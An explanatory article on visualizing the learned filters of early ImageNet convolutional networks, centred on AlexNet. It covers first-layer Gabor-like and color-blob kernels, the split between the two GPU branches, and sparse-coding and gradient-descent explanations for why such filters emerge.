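# Visualizing the learned filters and features of early ImageNet convolutional networks

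## What does it mean to visualize a filter or a feature?

Feature visualization is a family of techniques for making pictures of what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. Its best-known early results come from two papers on convolutional neural networks, the type of image classifier that came to dominate computer vision after 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network that others soon named AlexNet after the paper's first author, and showed the 96 small filters that the network's first layer had learned from photographs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to picture the layers above the first and reported flaws in AlexNet based on those pictures. Zeiler and Fergus also trained a modified network that made fewer errors. Interpreting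 either set of pictures takes some knowledge of how such a network computes.

### From pixels to feature maps

A color photograph enters the network as a height × width × 3 block of numbers. Each pixel has a number for red, green and blue, and the numbers for one color across the whole image form a channel. AlexNet takes 224 × 224 × 3 blocks, which contain 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides small arrays of learned weights, called filters or kernels, over this block. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the value underneath it, adds up the products, and adds a constant (the bias). The result is a single number, which is large when the patch under the filter is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative.

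A gray image is the easiest example because it has only one channel. Suppose each row of a 3 × 3 kernel is (−1, 0, +1), the bias is zero, and each row of the image is 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, 10, which makes a bright vertical bar on a dark background. Over the first three columns, each row of the kernel contributes −10 + 10 = 0, so the response is 0. One column to the right, the kernel covers 10, 10, 90 in each row, so each row contributes −10 + 90 = 80 and the response is 240. The response is 240 again at the next position, 0 in the middle of the bar, and −240 at the last position, where the bar ends. The kernel detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Its responses 0, 240, 240, 0, −240 form one row of a feature map, the grid of one kernel's responses at all positions in an image.

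Three more operations act on these numbers. The rectifier, or ReLU, is the function max(0, x), which sets negative responses to zero and turns the line into 0, 240, 240, 0, 0. This removes the bright-to-dark edge from the map, and only a second kernel with the opposite signs would detect it. The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves between applications. At stride 2, the example kernel would skip every other position and return 0, 240, −240 before rectification. In general, a kernel of width k with stride s fits an image of width n in ⌊(n − k + s)/s⌋ places, if one adds no border around the image. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighborhood. AlexNet pools over 3 × 3 windows spaced two apart, which would reduce the five rectified responses to two, 240 and 240. The pooled values still show that there was an edge, but not exactly where it was.

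For a color image, the kernel has a separate slice of weights for each channel, and the layer sums the products over all the slices, so each position still yields one number. A first-layer kernel in AlexNet measures 11 × 11 × 3 and has 363 weights. The layer stacks the feature maps of its 96 kernels into a block with 96 channels, where the photograph had three. On his page of convolution code at the University of Toronto, Krizhevsky writes that the filter outputs at one location can be treated as the channels of an input image to the next layer. Below, "unit" means one channel of a layer, including both the kernel and its feature map.

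The receptive field of a response is the region of the original photograph that can affect it. In AlexNet's first layer, this is the 11 × 11 pixel patch under the kernel. Receptive fields grow with depth. The first-layer kernel moves in steps of 4 pixels, and each pooled value combines three neighboring responses per side, so it depends on 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels per side. Neighboring pooled values are 8 pixels apart, so a second-layer kernel, which spans five of them per side, covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. The same arithmetic gives 163 pixels in the fifth layer, nearly three quarters of the input's width.

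### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web, labeled in roughly 22,000 categories by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. An annual competition that began in 2010 used a subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing. The usual score is the top-5 error, which is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

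AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which each output depends on every input to the layer. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has 60 million parameters. Its weights start as random noise, and training adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of the correct label. This took five to six days on two graphics cards. Nobody designs the kernels or tells the network to look for edges. In the 2012 competition, AlexNet reached a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network of the kind described here got 18.2%.

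Krizhevsky and colleagues split the kernels evenly between two graphics cards because each card had only 3 GB of memory. The cards exchange data only at certain layers, which do not include the second. Each of the 256 second-layer kernels therefore takes input from only the 48 first-layer feature maps on its own card, and measures 5 × 5 × 48.

### Filters, features and four kinds of picture

A filter is a set of weights that is fixed after training, so it is the same for every image and can be read from the saved network file. A feature, as used here, is the thing in an image that a unit responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of mesh. Because a feature depends on how the network behaves on images, identifying it generally requires running or analyzing the network. Authors often use the two words interchangeably, which causes little confusion in the first layer but a good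 deal in later ones.

The most direct way to picture a unit is to print its weights as an image. This requires no data at all.

Another method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, usually cropped to its receptive field. This works for units at any depth. But in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) noted that it is unclear how many images to keep or how to work out what they have in common, and that perhaps only part of each image caused the response. If nine patches all show a dog on a lawn, the unit may respond to the dog or to the lawn.

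Projection traces one strong response to a particular photograph back through the layers to the pixels, making the structures that contributed to it stand out. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, works this way.

The remaining option is to give up photographs and synthesize an image. Erhan and colleagues named this activation maximization. With the weights held fixed, one looks for

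x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation for the input image x and ρ fixes the image's overall strength, so that the search cannot win simply by turning up the contrast. Their procedure starts from random pixels, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, rescales the image to the permitted strength, and repeats until the activation stops growing.

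### Why printing the weights works only in the first layer

Before the rectifier, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, w · x + b. The product w · x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x, so among patches of the same strength ‖x‖, the sum is largest when x is a positive multiple of w. As Erhan and colleagues point out, the printed kernel is therefore also the solution to the activation-maximization problem. Filter and feature coincide here as closely as they ever do, but the picture shows only the unit's best stimulus and leaves out the many weaker ones. Changing a patch in a way that is uncorrelated with the kernel leaves the response unchanged, so very different patches can excite the unit equally.

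The kernel's three slices also correspond to the three colors of a screen, so one can display the weights for the red, green and blue channels in those colors and get an ordinary color image. Because weights can be negative but brightness can't, one first has to shift and rescale them, commonly so that a weight of zero appears as mid-gray. A color in the image can therefore indicate negative weights. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) explains that purple is "negative green", meaning that high red and blue values with a low green value mark a place where the filter has strong negative weights on the green channel. Likewise, yellow is negative blue and turquoise is negative red.

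None of this applies to the second layer. A kernel there has 48 slices, too many to display as color channels, and each slice weights the output of a first-layer kernel, perhaps one for a diagonal edge. Printing each slice as a separate gray tile of 5 × 5 squares would take 12,288 tiles for the layer, and a bright square would mean only that the unit responds more when a certain first-layer pattern occurs at a certain offset. To learn which pattern the whole kernel responds to most strongly, the reader would have to combine 48 tiles mentally with 48 first-layer kernels. Rectification, pooling and normalization also come between the two layers, so a second-layer response is not a weighted sum of pixels, and the weights do not correspond to a fixed pixel pattern.

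The limitation is severe in terms of sheer quantity. AlexNet's 96 printable kernels contain 34,848 weights, which is about 0.06% of its parameters.

### Pictures of learned features before 2012

In the 2000s, researchers already commonly printed first-layer filters to judge whether training had worked. For his 2009 thesis, for example, Krizhevsky trained restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn the statistical regularities of images without labels. Most of his models were not convolutional, and each hidden unit had a weight for every pixel of a 32 × 32 color image. The first attempts yielded filters that looked like noise, so he treated them as failures. Training on 8 × 8 patches gave the edge detectors he was hoping for, and a larger model with 10,000 hidden units later learned similar ones from whole images. He also noticed that on images without a certain preprocessing step, the filters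 spent a long time as isolated dots, each copying a pixel, before they turned into edges, so someone who looked too early would have concluded that learning was over. For each second-layer unit, he showed the four first-layer filters with the strongest positive connections to it and the four with the strongest negative ones, instead of printing its weights. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, Krizhevsky (2010) moved on to a two-layer model with convolutional units, trained on 1.6 million of the same tiny images.

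In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues scaled deep belief networks to images of realistic size. They visualized a deeper unit by adding up the images of the units below it, each weighted by the strength of its connection. The sum takes little computation and gives a single image per unit, but it ignores the network's nonlinear steps. Erhan and colleagues add that including only the few strongest connections in the sum can be misleading.

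Their alternative was activation maximization, which they tested on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. For a given unit, searches from nine random starting points mostly produced about the same picture, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Some third-layer units trained on digits preferred shapes like incomplete digits, and some units trained on natural patches preferred corners. One network's first layer looked poor, without the clean localized edges one expects from natural images, but its second layer contained well-formed edge and grating detectors. They remark that the network might have seemed a bad model if judged only by its printed weights. This is a reason to be cautious about grading a network by its first layer, although it comes from a single case.

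The method also had trouble with larger inputs. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one answer, and AlexNet's input images are more than eleven times as wide. Zeiler and Fergus later objected that the method needs careful initialization and, more importantly, that a single best image doesn't show how much the stimulus can vary before the unit stops responding. Researchers nonetheless used it on large networks before AlexNet appeared. *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), by Quoc Le and colleagues, became famous for its "cat neuron", a unit that responded to cat faces in a network trained without labels. According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Le's group used the technique of Erhan and colleagues to visualize what that network had learned.

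The AlexNet paper used none of these methods for the network's deeper layers, and it has no pictures of the second to fifth convolutional layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the first-layer kernels. They also used the 4,096 numbers of the last hidden layer as a description of each photograph and looked up the training images with the most similar descriptions. A query with an elephant returned elephants in other poses, even though the pixels hardly matched.

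## What do AlexNet's 96 first-layer kernels show?

Figure 3 of the AlexNet paper shows the 96 first-layer kernels as a grid of small color tiles. Many tiles contain light and dark stripes at some angle, or a single edge, and others contain soft patches of color. The top 48 tiles come from one of the two graphics cards and the bottom 48 from the other. Gray stripes fill most of the top half, and most of the color is in the bottom half. Krizhevsky and colleagues comment on the figure in only a few sentences, which list "frequency- and orientation-selective kernels" and "colored blobs" and point out the difference between the cards.

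The 96 kernels contain a tiny part of the network's parameters but account for a much larger share of its computation, because the layer applies the same weights at every position. At stride 4, a kernel fits into the image in 55 places per side. (This count assumes a 227-pixel input, which *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports for the copy of AlexNet in the Caffe software library. The 224-pixel input stated in the AlexNet paper would give 54.) Applying the 34,848 weights at all 55 × 55 positions takes about 105 million multiplications, roughly a seventh of all those the network performs on one photograph.

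### How a kernel becomes a tile

There is more than one way to shift and rescale the weights for a screen. One common conversion sends the smallest weight to 0 and the largest to 255:

v = 255 × (w − w_min) / (w_max − w_min).

The neuroscientist Hiroshi Tamura displays kernels this way in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* (2024). This formula does not always map a weight of zero to mid-gray. If a kernel's weights run from −0.1 to 0.3, zero becomes 64, a dark gray, and a reader who expects mid-gray will mistake weights near zero for strongly negative ones. Dividing every weight by the largest absolute value before shifting avoids the problem but loses some contrast.

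Applying either conversion to each tile separately discards the kernel's strength. A kernel whose weights are a hundred times smaller than its neighbor's will look just as vivid, and the leftover noise in a kernel that learned nothing can look like a texture. Using a single scale for all 96 tiles preserves their relative strength, but the weak kernels fade to an even gray. The AlexNet paper does not state which scaling it used.

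Readers also can't tell from the tile whether the program printed the weights or their negatives. Printing the negatives would swap the bright and dark stripes and give each blob its complementary color, orange for blue or green for magenta, and the result would look equally plausible. The sign matters because, with the rectifier, a kernel and its negative respond to opposite patterns.

The printed kernels don't include the bias. In the 3 × 3 example with the bright vertical bar, the response at the edge was 240 with a bias of zero. With a bias of −300 it would be −60, which the rectifier sets to zero, so the unit would not respond to that edge even though its printed kernel would look the same. A tile therefore shows the pattern a unit responds to best, but not how strong that pattern must be to produce a response.

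### The striped kernels and the Gabor function

The usual description of a striped kernel is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out with distance from the center:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ),

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential is the Gaussian envelope that confines them. The amplitude A sets the overall strength. The angle θ is the wave's direction of travel, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes. The wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next. The phase φ shifts the stripes within the envelope, which determines whether the center falls on a bright stripe, a dark one or the border between them. The width of the envelope is σ, and γ controls its shape. When γ is below 1, the envelope stretches along the stripes.

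For an example on AlexNet's 11-pixel grid, let x and y run from −5 to 5 and take A = 1, θ = 0, λ = 6, σ = 2, γ = 1 and φ = 0. From the center outward, the cosine is 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and the envelope is 1, 0.88, 0.61, 0.32, 0.14, 0.04. Multiplying them gives the middle row of the kernel:

0.02, −0.07, −0.32, −0.30, 0.44, 1.00, 0.44, −0.30, −0.32, −0.07, 0.02.

The other rows contain these numbers multiplied by a factor that falls to 0.61 two rows from the middle and 0.04 at the top and bottom. Printed as a tile, the kernel is a bright vertical stripe with a dark stripe on each side, fading to gray before the border.

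Suppose the kernel now sits on a vertical grating with the same wavelength, whose values swing between −1 and 1 and whose bright stripe lies at the center. The weighted sum is 12.4. Turning the grating to horizontal reduces it to 0.3. Sliding the vertical grating sideways by half a wavelength gives −12.4, which the rectifier removes. An even patch with a value of 1 everywhere yields 2.7, so this kernel has a slight response to plain brightness as well. Changing the phase to −90° gets rid of that. The middle row becomes

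0.04, 0.12, 0, −0.53, −0.76, 0, 0.76, 0.53, 0, −0.12, −0.04,

which sums to zero. It is a smooth version of the (−1, 0, +1) edge detector, so the edges and the stripes in Figure 3 can both come from one formula with different phases.

The Gabor formula is an idealization. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not fit Gabor functions to their kernels, and each learned kernel has 363 free weights that need not follow any formula. Research on why training produces filters so close to Gabor functions began before AlexNet.

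### Color blobs

In a gray striped kernel, the red, green and blue slices are nearly identical. In a color blob, they have opposite signs, which makes the unit color-opponent, meaning that light of one color raises its response and light of a contrasting color lowers it. With weights of +1 for red, 0 for green and −1 for blue, a gray pixel of any brightness contributes 0 because its red and blue values are equal. An orange pixel (230, 140, 40) contributes 230 − 40 = 190, and a sky-blue pixel (80, 140, 220) contributes 80 − 220 = −140.

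A blob applies roughly the same color weighting over a large part of its 11 × 11 area, so it responds to the average color of the patch and hardly at all to the shapes in it. In the Gabor formula, its wavelength is longer than the kernel is wide. Some kernels fall between the two groups. Tamura points to one in his own networks, with a horizontal yellow band against a blue one, that is selective for both color and orientation.

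Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, studied which directions in color space AlexNet's units prefer. They found that these directions are decorrelated. A response along one predicts little about the response along another, so the network represents color with little redundancy. They compared this to the second stage of color processing in primates.

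### Measuring color and orientation

Judging by eye which kernels are colored is quick, but the judgments are hard to compare between networks. Several groups have quantified the kernels' color, but their methods measure different things.

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017) measured how units respond to color. They ran photographs through a network in color and in grayscale, averaged each unit's activation over all positions and photographs, and subtracted the grayscale average from the color one. They classed a unit as color-sensitive if the difference, positive or negative, exceeded twice the standard deviation for its layer. By this criterion, 7.1% of units in VGG-19, a deeper network from 2014, were color-sensitive, with small variations between layers. For AlexNet, they report only that the conclusions were analogous.

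The steadiness of that percentage is weak evidence that color sensitivity stays constant across layers, because the threshold adapts to each layer. In any normal distribution centered on zero, about 4.6% of the values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, whatever its width. A layer full of strongly colored kernels can thus have the same percentage as a layer with almost none. The average sensitivity per layer avoids this problem and falls with depth. Flachot and Gegenfurtner likewise found that AlexNet's higher layers respond less to color on average than its early ones.

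Engilberge and colleagues then showed the color-sensitive units 100 flat-color images that stepped through the hues. Most units had one or two preferred hues. Some did not respond to any flat color, presumably because these images have no shapes or textures. A kernel with a yellow band beside a blue band would behave this way, because its two halves cancel on a uniform patch.

Rafegas and Vanrell also computed a color selectivity index for each unit by comparing its responses to color and grayscale images. As *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* explains, they also averaged the image crops that activate a unit most strongly into a picture called a neuron feature. A clear hue in the average suggests that the unit responds only to that hue, and a grayish average suggests that it depends less on color. The method assumes that a kernel's color properties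 match those of its average patch. This assumption is unnecessary for first-layer kernels, whose weights can be viewed directly. The method is more useful in deeper layers, where Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, also started from the patches with the strongest responses. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, they found that preferred hues are spread broadly in early layers and lie mainly along a blue-orange axis in late ones.

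Tamura took his measurements for the first layer from the weights. He correlates the red, green and blue slices of a kernel with one another, picks the lowest of the three correlations, r_min, and computes

color index = 0.5 − 0.5 × r_min.

Identical slices have a correlation of 1 and give an index of 0. If two slices are exact opposites, the correlation is −1 and the index is 1. For orientation, he decomposes the kernel into waves with a Fourier transform and compares the amplitude at the preferred orientation, A_p, with the amplitude at right angles to it, A_o:

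orientation index = (A_p − A_o) / (A_p + A_o).

Replacing the amplitudes with the two grating responses from the Gabor example gives (12.4 − 0.3) / (12.4 + 0.3), or 0.95. A third measure is the preferred spatial frequency in cycles per kernel, which is 11/6, or about 1.8, in the example.

Tamura applied these measures to 16 variants of AlexNet that he trained himself. One red blob had a color index of 0.994, an orientation index of 0.027 and a preferred frequency of zero. A gray kernel with oblique stripes had a color index of 0.001, an orientation index of 0.770 and a preferred frequency of 2 cycles. Across 117 kernels in one network, color index correlated negatively with orientation index (−0.57) and frequency (−0.66), while orientation index correlated positively with frequency (+0.68). All 16 networks showed the same relationships. Kernels in such layers therefore tend to be either gray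 stripes or color blobs, though a minority score high on both color and orientation.

### The division between the two graphics cards

Krizhevsky and colleagues describe the kernels on one GPU as largely "color-agnostic" and those on the other as largely "color-specific". They report that this split appears in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, though which GPU learns which kind can vary. They attribute the split to the restricted connections between the GPUs.

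Both cards receive the whole image in all three colors, so the input doesn't explain a difference between their kernels. Connections are first restricted at the second layer, where each kernel takes input only from the feature maps on its own card. A fully connected set of kernels in this layer would have 5 × 5 × 96 × 256 = 614,400 weights, but AlexNet has half as many because it omits the connections between cards. The third layer takes input from the maps on both cards.

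The restriction also applies to learning. Training adjusts each first-layer kernel according to its effect on the final error, and that effect passes only through the 128 second-layer kernels on the same GPU. A gray kernel and a color kernel on different GPUs therefore never provide input to the same second-layer unit.

The paper doesn't measure the division, give the number of runs, or compare the network with an unrestricted one. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) use "branch" for a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to the information passing through parallel layers, and "branch specialization" for the tendency of related features to gather in one branch. They report that the gray-and-color division returns consistently when AlexNet is retrained. It also appears in other architectures if the first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained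 on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Synthesized images for AlexNet's second layer show the same division. In AlexNet's later layers, which also have restricted connections, they saw only dozens of small clusters and found it hard to be sure that these were more than noise.

Their article also gives two probabilities for InceptionV1 rather than AlexNet. InceptionV1 is a Google network whose layers have four parallel branches of unequal size. In one layer, all 9 units that distinguish black-and-white from color are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. If features were assigned to branches at random, each would have a one-in-eight chance of being there, and the chance for all nine would be below 1 in 10⁸. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch with 96 of the 480 units, for which the chance is below 1 in 10²⁰. These probabilities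 clearly rule out random placement, but that branch also has larger kernels than the others, so certain features might form there for reasons unrelated to branching. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers are similar in scale and content, so kernel size alone would not explain why color detectors group together in one and curve detectors in the other.

Krizhevsky et al. don't say how many times they retrained AlexNet. Tamura trained 16 networks, each with two streams (his word for branches) that stay separate through all five convolutional layers. Each network started from different random weights, and some had different batch sizes or learning rates. The color index differed significantly between the two streams' first-layer kernels in 12 of the 16 networks, and the orientation index and preferred frequency each differed significantly in 10. All three differed in eight networks, and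 in each of those the more colorful stream also had weaker orientation selectivity and lower preferred frequencies. In the least divided example, the streams' median color indices were 0.007 and 0.019, which is not a significant difference.

A clear division in the first layer is therefore usual but not certain, at least in this variant, which does not exactly repeat the 2012 experiment. AlexNet's two halves meet again at the third layer, and Tamura's networks were much less accurate. Their top five guesses included the correct label for 48% to 53% of images, compared with about 82% for a single AlexNet. Smaller batches tended to give a sharper division, although networks with the same batch size also varied widely. Sharpness was unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.03).

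The two streams differed in color more consistently in the deeper layers of the same networks. Tamura synthesized the best stimulus for each unit and found a significant color difference between the streams in 15 of the 16 networks at the second and third layers, and in all 16 at the fourth and fifth. These include the network with no significant first-layer difference, so two streams can apparently start with similar kernels and still come to use color differently.

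He also trained three other designs, one network each. The table gives typical first-layer values for two of them and for a two-stream AlexNet with clearly divided streams. The color and orientation values are medians, and the frequencies are means.

| Network | Stream | Color index | Orientation index | Frequency (cycles per kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stream AlexNet | Color | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
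| | Gray | 0.005 | 0.77 | 1.91 |
| Two-stream ResNet26 | Color | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| | Gray | 0.027 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Three-stream AlexNet | Color | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| | Gray, coarse stripes | 0.018 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| | Gray, fine stripes | 0.002 | 0.85 | 2.31 |

The remaining design, a two-stream VGG11 with 3 × 3 kernels, is a weaker case because the typical kernel in both streams was nearly gray. The difference between the streams' medians, 0.0008 and 0.022, was still significant.

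Tamura silenced the streams one at a time to see what each contributes. Silencing a stream reduced accuracy more for animal categories than for inanimate ones in 27 of 32 cases, and the difference was greater for streams with more colorful first-layer kernels (correlation 0.59). He cautions that the result depends on the training images, and that the streams might specialize differently in a network trained on scenes or faces.

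### Explanations for the division

The claim that restricted connections cause the grouping has the best support. The grouping appears when researchers add branches to different architectures, and it becomes finer with more branches. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, went as far as 32 first-layer streams of two kernels each, which merge in pairs from one layer to the next until two streams are left. Across 16 trained networks, kernels in the same stream were more alike in how selective they were for orientation and color than kernels whose streams merged only much later. The difference in color selectivity rose sharply between kernels on opposite sides of the last merger, which amounts to AlexNet's division into two halves. The two kernels in a stream often shared a preference too. In one pair, both preferred stripes within two degrees of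 vertical, but with light and dark almost reversed.

To test whether the gradual merging was responsible, Tamura trained eight networks in which the 32 streams stay separate until the fully connected layers. Partners still resembled each other, so gradual merging isn't necessary, although many kernels stayed blank. The resemblance was weaker in a smaller network with eight streams. When he silenced single streams, accuracy fell further if the stream's two kernels had similar degrees of selectivity, but whether they preferred the same orientation or hue made no difference. He concludes that the mechanism is unclear. He suggests that kernels become alike because they send their output to the same second-layer units. This fits his data and AlexNet's wiring, but he did not vary that factor independently of the others.

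How can branches with the same design grow apart at all? Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, approach this mathematically. They consider a network whose output is the sum of M identical branches, f(x) = v₁(x) + … + v_M(x), which differ only in their random starting weights. For a weight w_k in branch k, the chain rule splits the gradient of the error L into two factors:

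∂L/∂w_k = (∂v_k/∂w_k)ᵀ · (dL/df).

The factor dL/df is the same for every branch and depends on how wrong the whole network is about an example. Once the branches together get the example right, this factor vanishes and they all stop learning from it. The factor ∂v_k/∂w_k is specific to branch k and is small if that branch hardly reacts to the example, so the correction goes mostly to branches that already react. A small initial advantage can therefore determine which branch handles which examples.

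They tested the idea on toy problems with four data points and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 16 branches, some specialized in certain classes and others became inactive. Among the branches that recognized horses and deer, one responded more to close-ups of heads and another to whole bodies. The factorization is exact for branches whose outputs are added at the end, but it applies only loosely to AlexNet, whose halves pass separate feature maps to a shared third layer. It is also not specific to color, and would apply equally to a network that put horizontal edges on one card and vertical edges on the other.

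Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. The early part of a branch benefits from forming features that the later part can use, and the later part benefits from building on what the early part already supplies, so a slight initial lean toward color would reinforce itself. They present this as an intuition and did not test it, for example by tracking the kernels during training.

"Branch Specialization" looks for evidence on why the dividing line is color. It hypothesizes that networks without branches already contain two groups of units that are only loosely connected to each other, and that branches just make the groups visible. To check this, the paper examines the connections between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. These connections form a table with one column per first-layer unit and one row per second-layer unit. The paper takes the absolute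 values, so that only the strength of a connection counts, and applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a table down into simple patterns ordered by size. For example, suppose that connections have strength 3 within a color group and within a gray group, and strength 1 between the groups. After subtracting the average of 2, a single pattern accounts for the whole table. Every color unit has a score of +1, every gray unit has a score of −1, and each entry is the product of the scores of the two units it connects.

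In InceptionV1, the largest pattern separated color units from black-and-white ones, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places. Gray and color kernels thus tend to feed different second-layer units even when nothing forces them to. The second-largest pattern seemed to follow spatial frequency, so Voss and colleagues predicted that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. They built a small network with four first-layer branches. One branch learned fine black-and-white patterns, one learned medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one learned medium color patterns, and one learned coarse color patterns. Tamura's three-stream network, which has separate streams for coarse and fine gray stripes, also fits the prediction. Each result comes from a single network, and neither experiment shows that branches form around groups that would have existed without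 them, but this is the only proposed explanation that researchers have used to predict a new division before anyone looked for it.

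## Why do networks trained on photographs learn edge and color filters?

Splitting AlexNet across two graphics cards separates its kernels into gray and colored ones, but neither the split nor anything else specific to AlexNet explains why the kernels are stripes and blobs. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) notes that such kernels appear in the first layer of networks that classify labeled photographs and also of networks that model unlabeled ones. They are so common that people who get anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a bug. These networks all learn from photographs through some form of step-by-step training, and most explanations start from either the photographs or the training.

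### What photographs contain

Neighboring pixels tend to have similar values. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) reports a correlation above 0.5 even between pixels 10 positions apart. Storing a separate number for each pixel is therefore redundant, because one could guess much of that number from the neighbors. Chowers and Weiss credit the neuroscientist Horace Barlow with the idea that early vision should remove this redundancy.

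Principal component analysis, the simplest way to remove correlations between pixels, finds patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across patches and ranks them by how much those strengths vary. For patches of photographs, each pattern is roughly a wave that covers the whole patch, and the strengths of coarse waves vary more than those of fine ones. Correlations between pairs of pixels can therefore explain the stripes of a Gabor function, but not the envelope that confines them to one spot.

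In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained the envelope too. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, they describe a patch I as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and minimize

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

The first term penalizes differences between the patch and its reconstruction. The second penalizes using many patterns at once. S can be the absolute value |aᵢ|, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Training alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch with the patterns fixed, and shifting the patterns slightly to lower E with the coefficients fixed. Training also has to limit the size of the patterns, since larger patterns with smaller coefficients would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

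A code with one coefficient of 2 and a code with four coefficients of 1 both have a sum of squares of 4, but with S = |a| the penalty is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. The penalty therefore favors patterns that account for a lot of a patch when they occur and are absent from most patches. Photographs consist largely of smooth surfaces with boundaries between them. Reproducing one sharp boundary takes many single pixels. It also takes many waves, because each wave extends into the smooth parts, where others have to cancel it. A pattern with the boundary's position and angle can reproduce it almost alone, provided the pattern isn't too long, because boundaries bend and end. In Olshausen and Field's experiment, random starting patterns turned into localized, oriented ones that resemble Gabor functions.

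Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reported similar results in 1997 in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters*. Independent component analysis looks for a square matrix W of filters whose responses u = Wx are statistically independent, so that knowing one response gives no information about the others. In one common form, it maximizes

log |det W| − Σᵢ S(uᵢ),

averaged over patches. The determinant keeps the filters from shrinking to nothing or becoming copies of each other, and S is the same kind of penalty as in sparse coding, which is why the two methods agree. This one is the closer analogy to AlexNet's first layer, because its responses are plain weighted sums of pixels. In 2000, Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen applied it to color patches. The resulting features fell into bright-dark, red-green and blue-yellow groups, so color opponency also emerges without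 labels.

None of these experiments involves a classification task or deeper layers, so photographs alone evidently contain enough structure to produce Gabor-like filters. But AlexNet's training minimizes classification error and has no term that rewards sparse or independent responses, so we still need to explain why it learns nearly the same filters.

### From image statistics to gradient descent

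Chowers and Weiss approach this through a quantity that is easy to calculate. They take the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the training patches and measure how strongly the K kernels wₖ respond to each one:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

The values eᵢ form the layer's energy profile. The profile is nearly flat for randomly initialized kernels. After training, it peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low for very coarse and very fine patterns.

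They derive a formula for this profile in a much simpler network, which has one convolutional layer, no rectifier, and an output that averages over all positions. They assume that different patches in an image are uncorrelated, and that the labels are uncorrelated with each principal component. If the starting weights are very small, then after t steps with learning rate η,

eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ| / sᵢ,

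where sᵢ is the typical strength of component i in the training patches. The labels have dropped out of the formula, although training needs something to fit. What it fits are chance correlations between labels and components, which exist in any finite dataset and are proportional to sᵢ.

Suppose a coarse, a medium and a fine component have strengths 10, 3 and 1, and η is 0.005. After one step, the profile is 0.05, 0.015, 0.005, so the kernels mostly pick up coarse patterns. After 20 steps, it is 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, peaking at the medium component. If training continued forever, the profile would approach 0.10, 0.33, 1.00, which is 1/sᵢ. This limit is called whitening, because the kernels then amplify each component in inverse proportion to its strength in the images. One would therefore expect kernels to prefer medium detail when training stops partway.

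The formula fits real networks well, even though they have rectifiers, many layers and a different loss. Its correlation with the measured profile averages 0.90 for five ImageNet networks and 0.94 for VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.1 for random kernels. Chowers and Weiss chose t to give the best fit, so these correlations somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy. In a better test, they multiplied one component of every patch by a constant before training, and the network's profile changed as the formula predicted.

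However, very different sets of kernels can have the same energy profile. For example, replacing a vertically striped kernel and a horizontally striped one with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, produces two plaid kernels but leaves the profile unchanged. The formula therefore explains why the layer as a whole favors certain frequencies, but not why individual kernels are oriented or localized.

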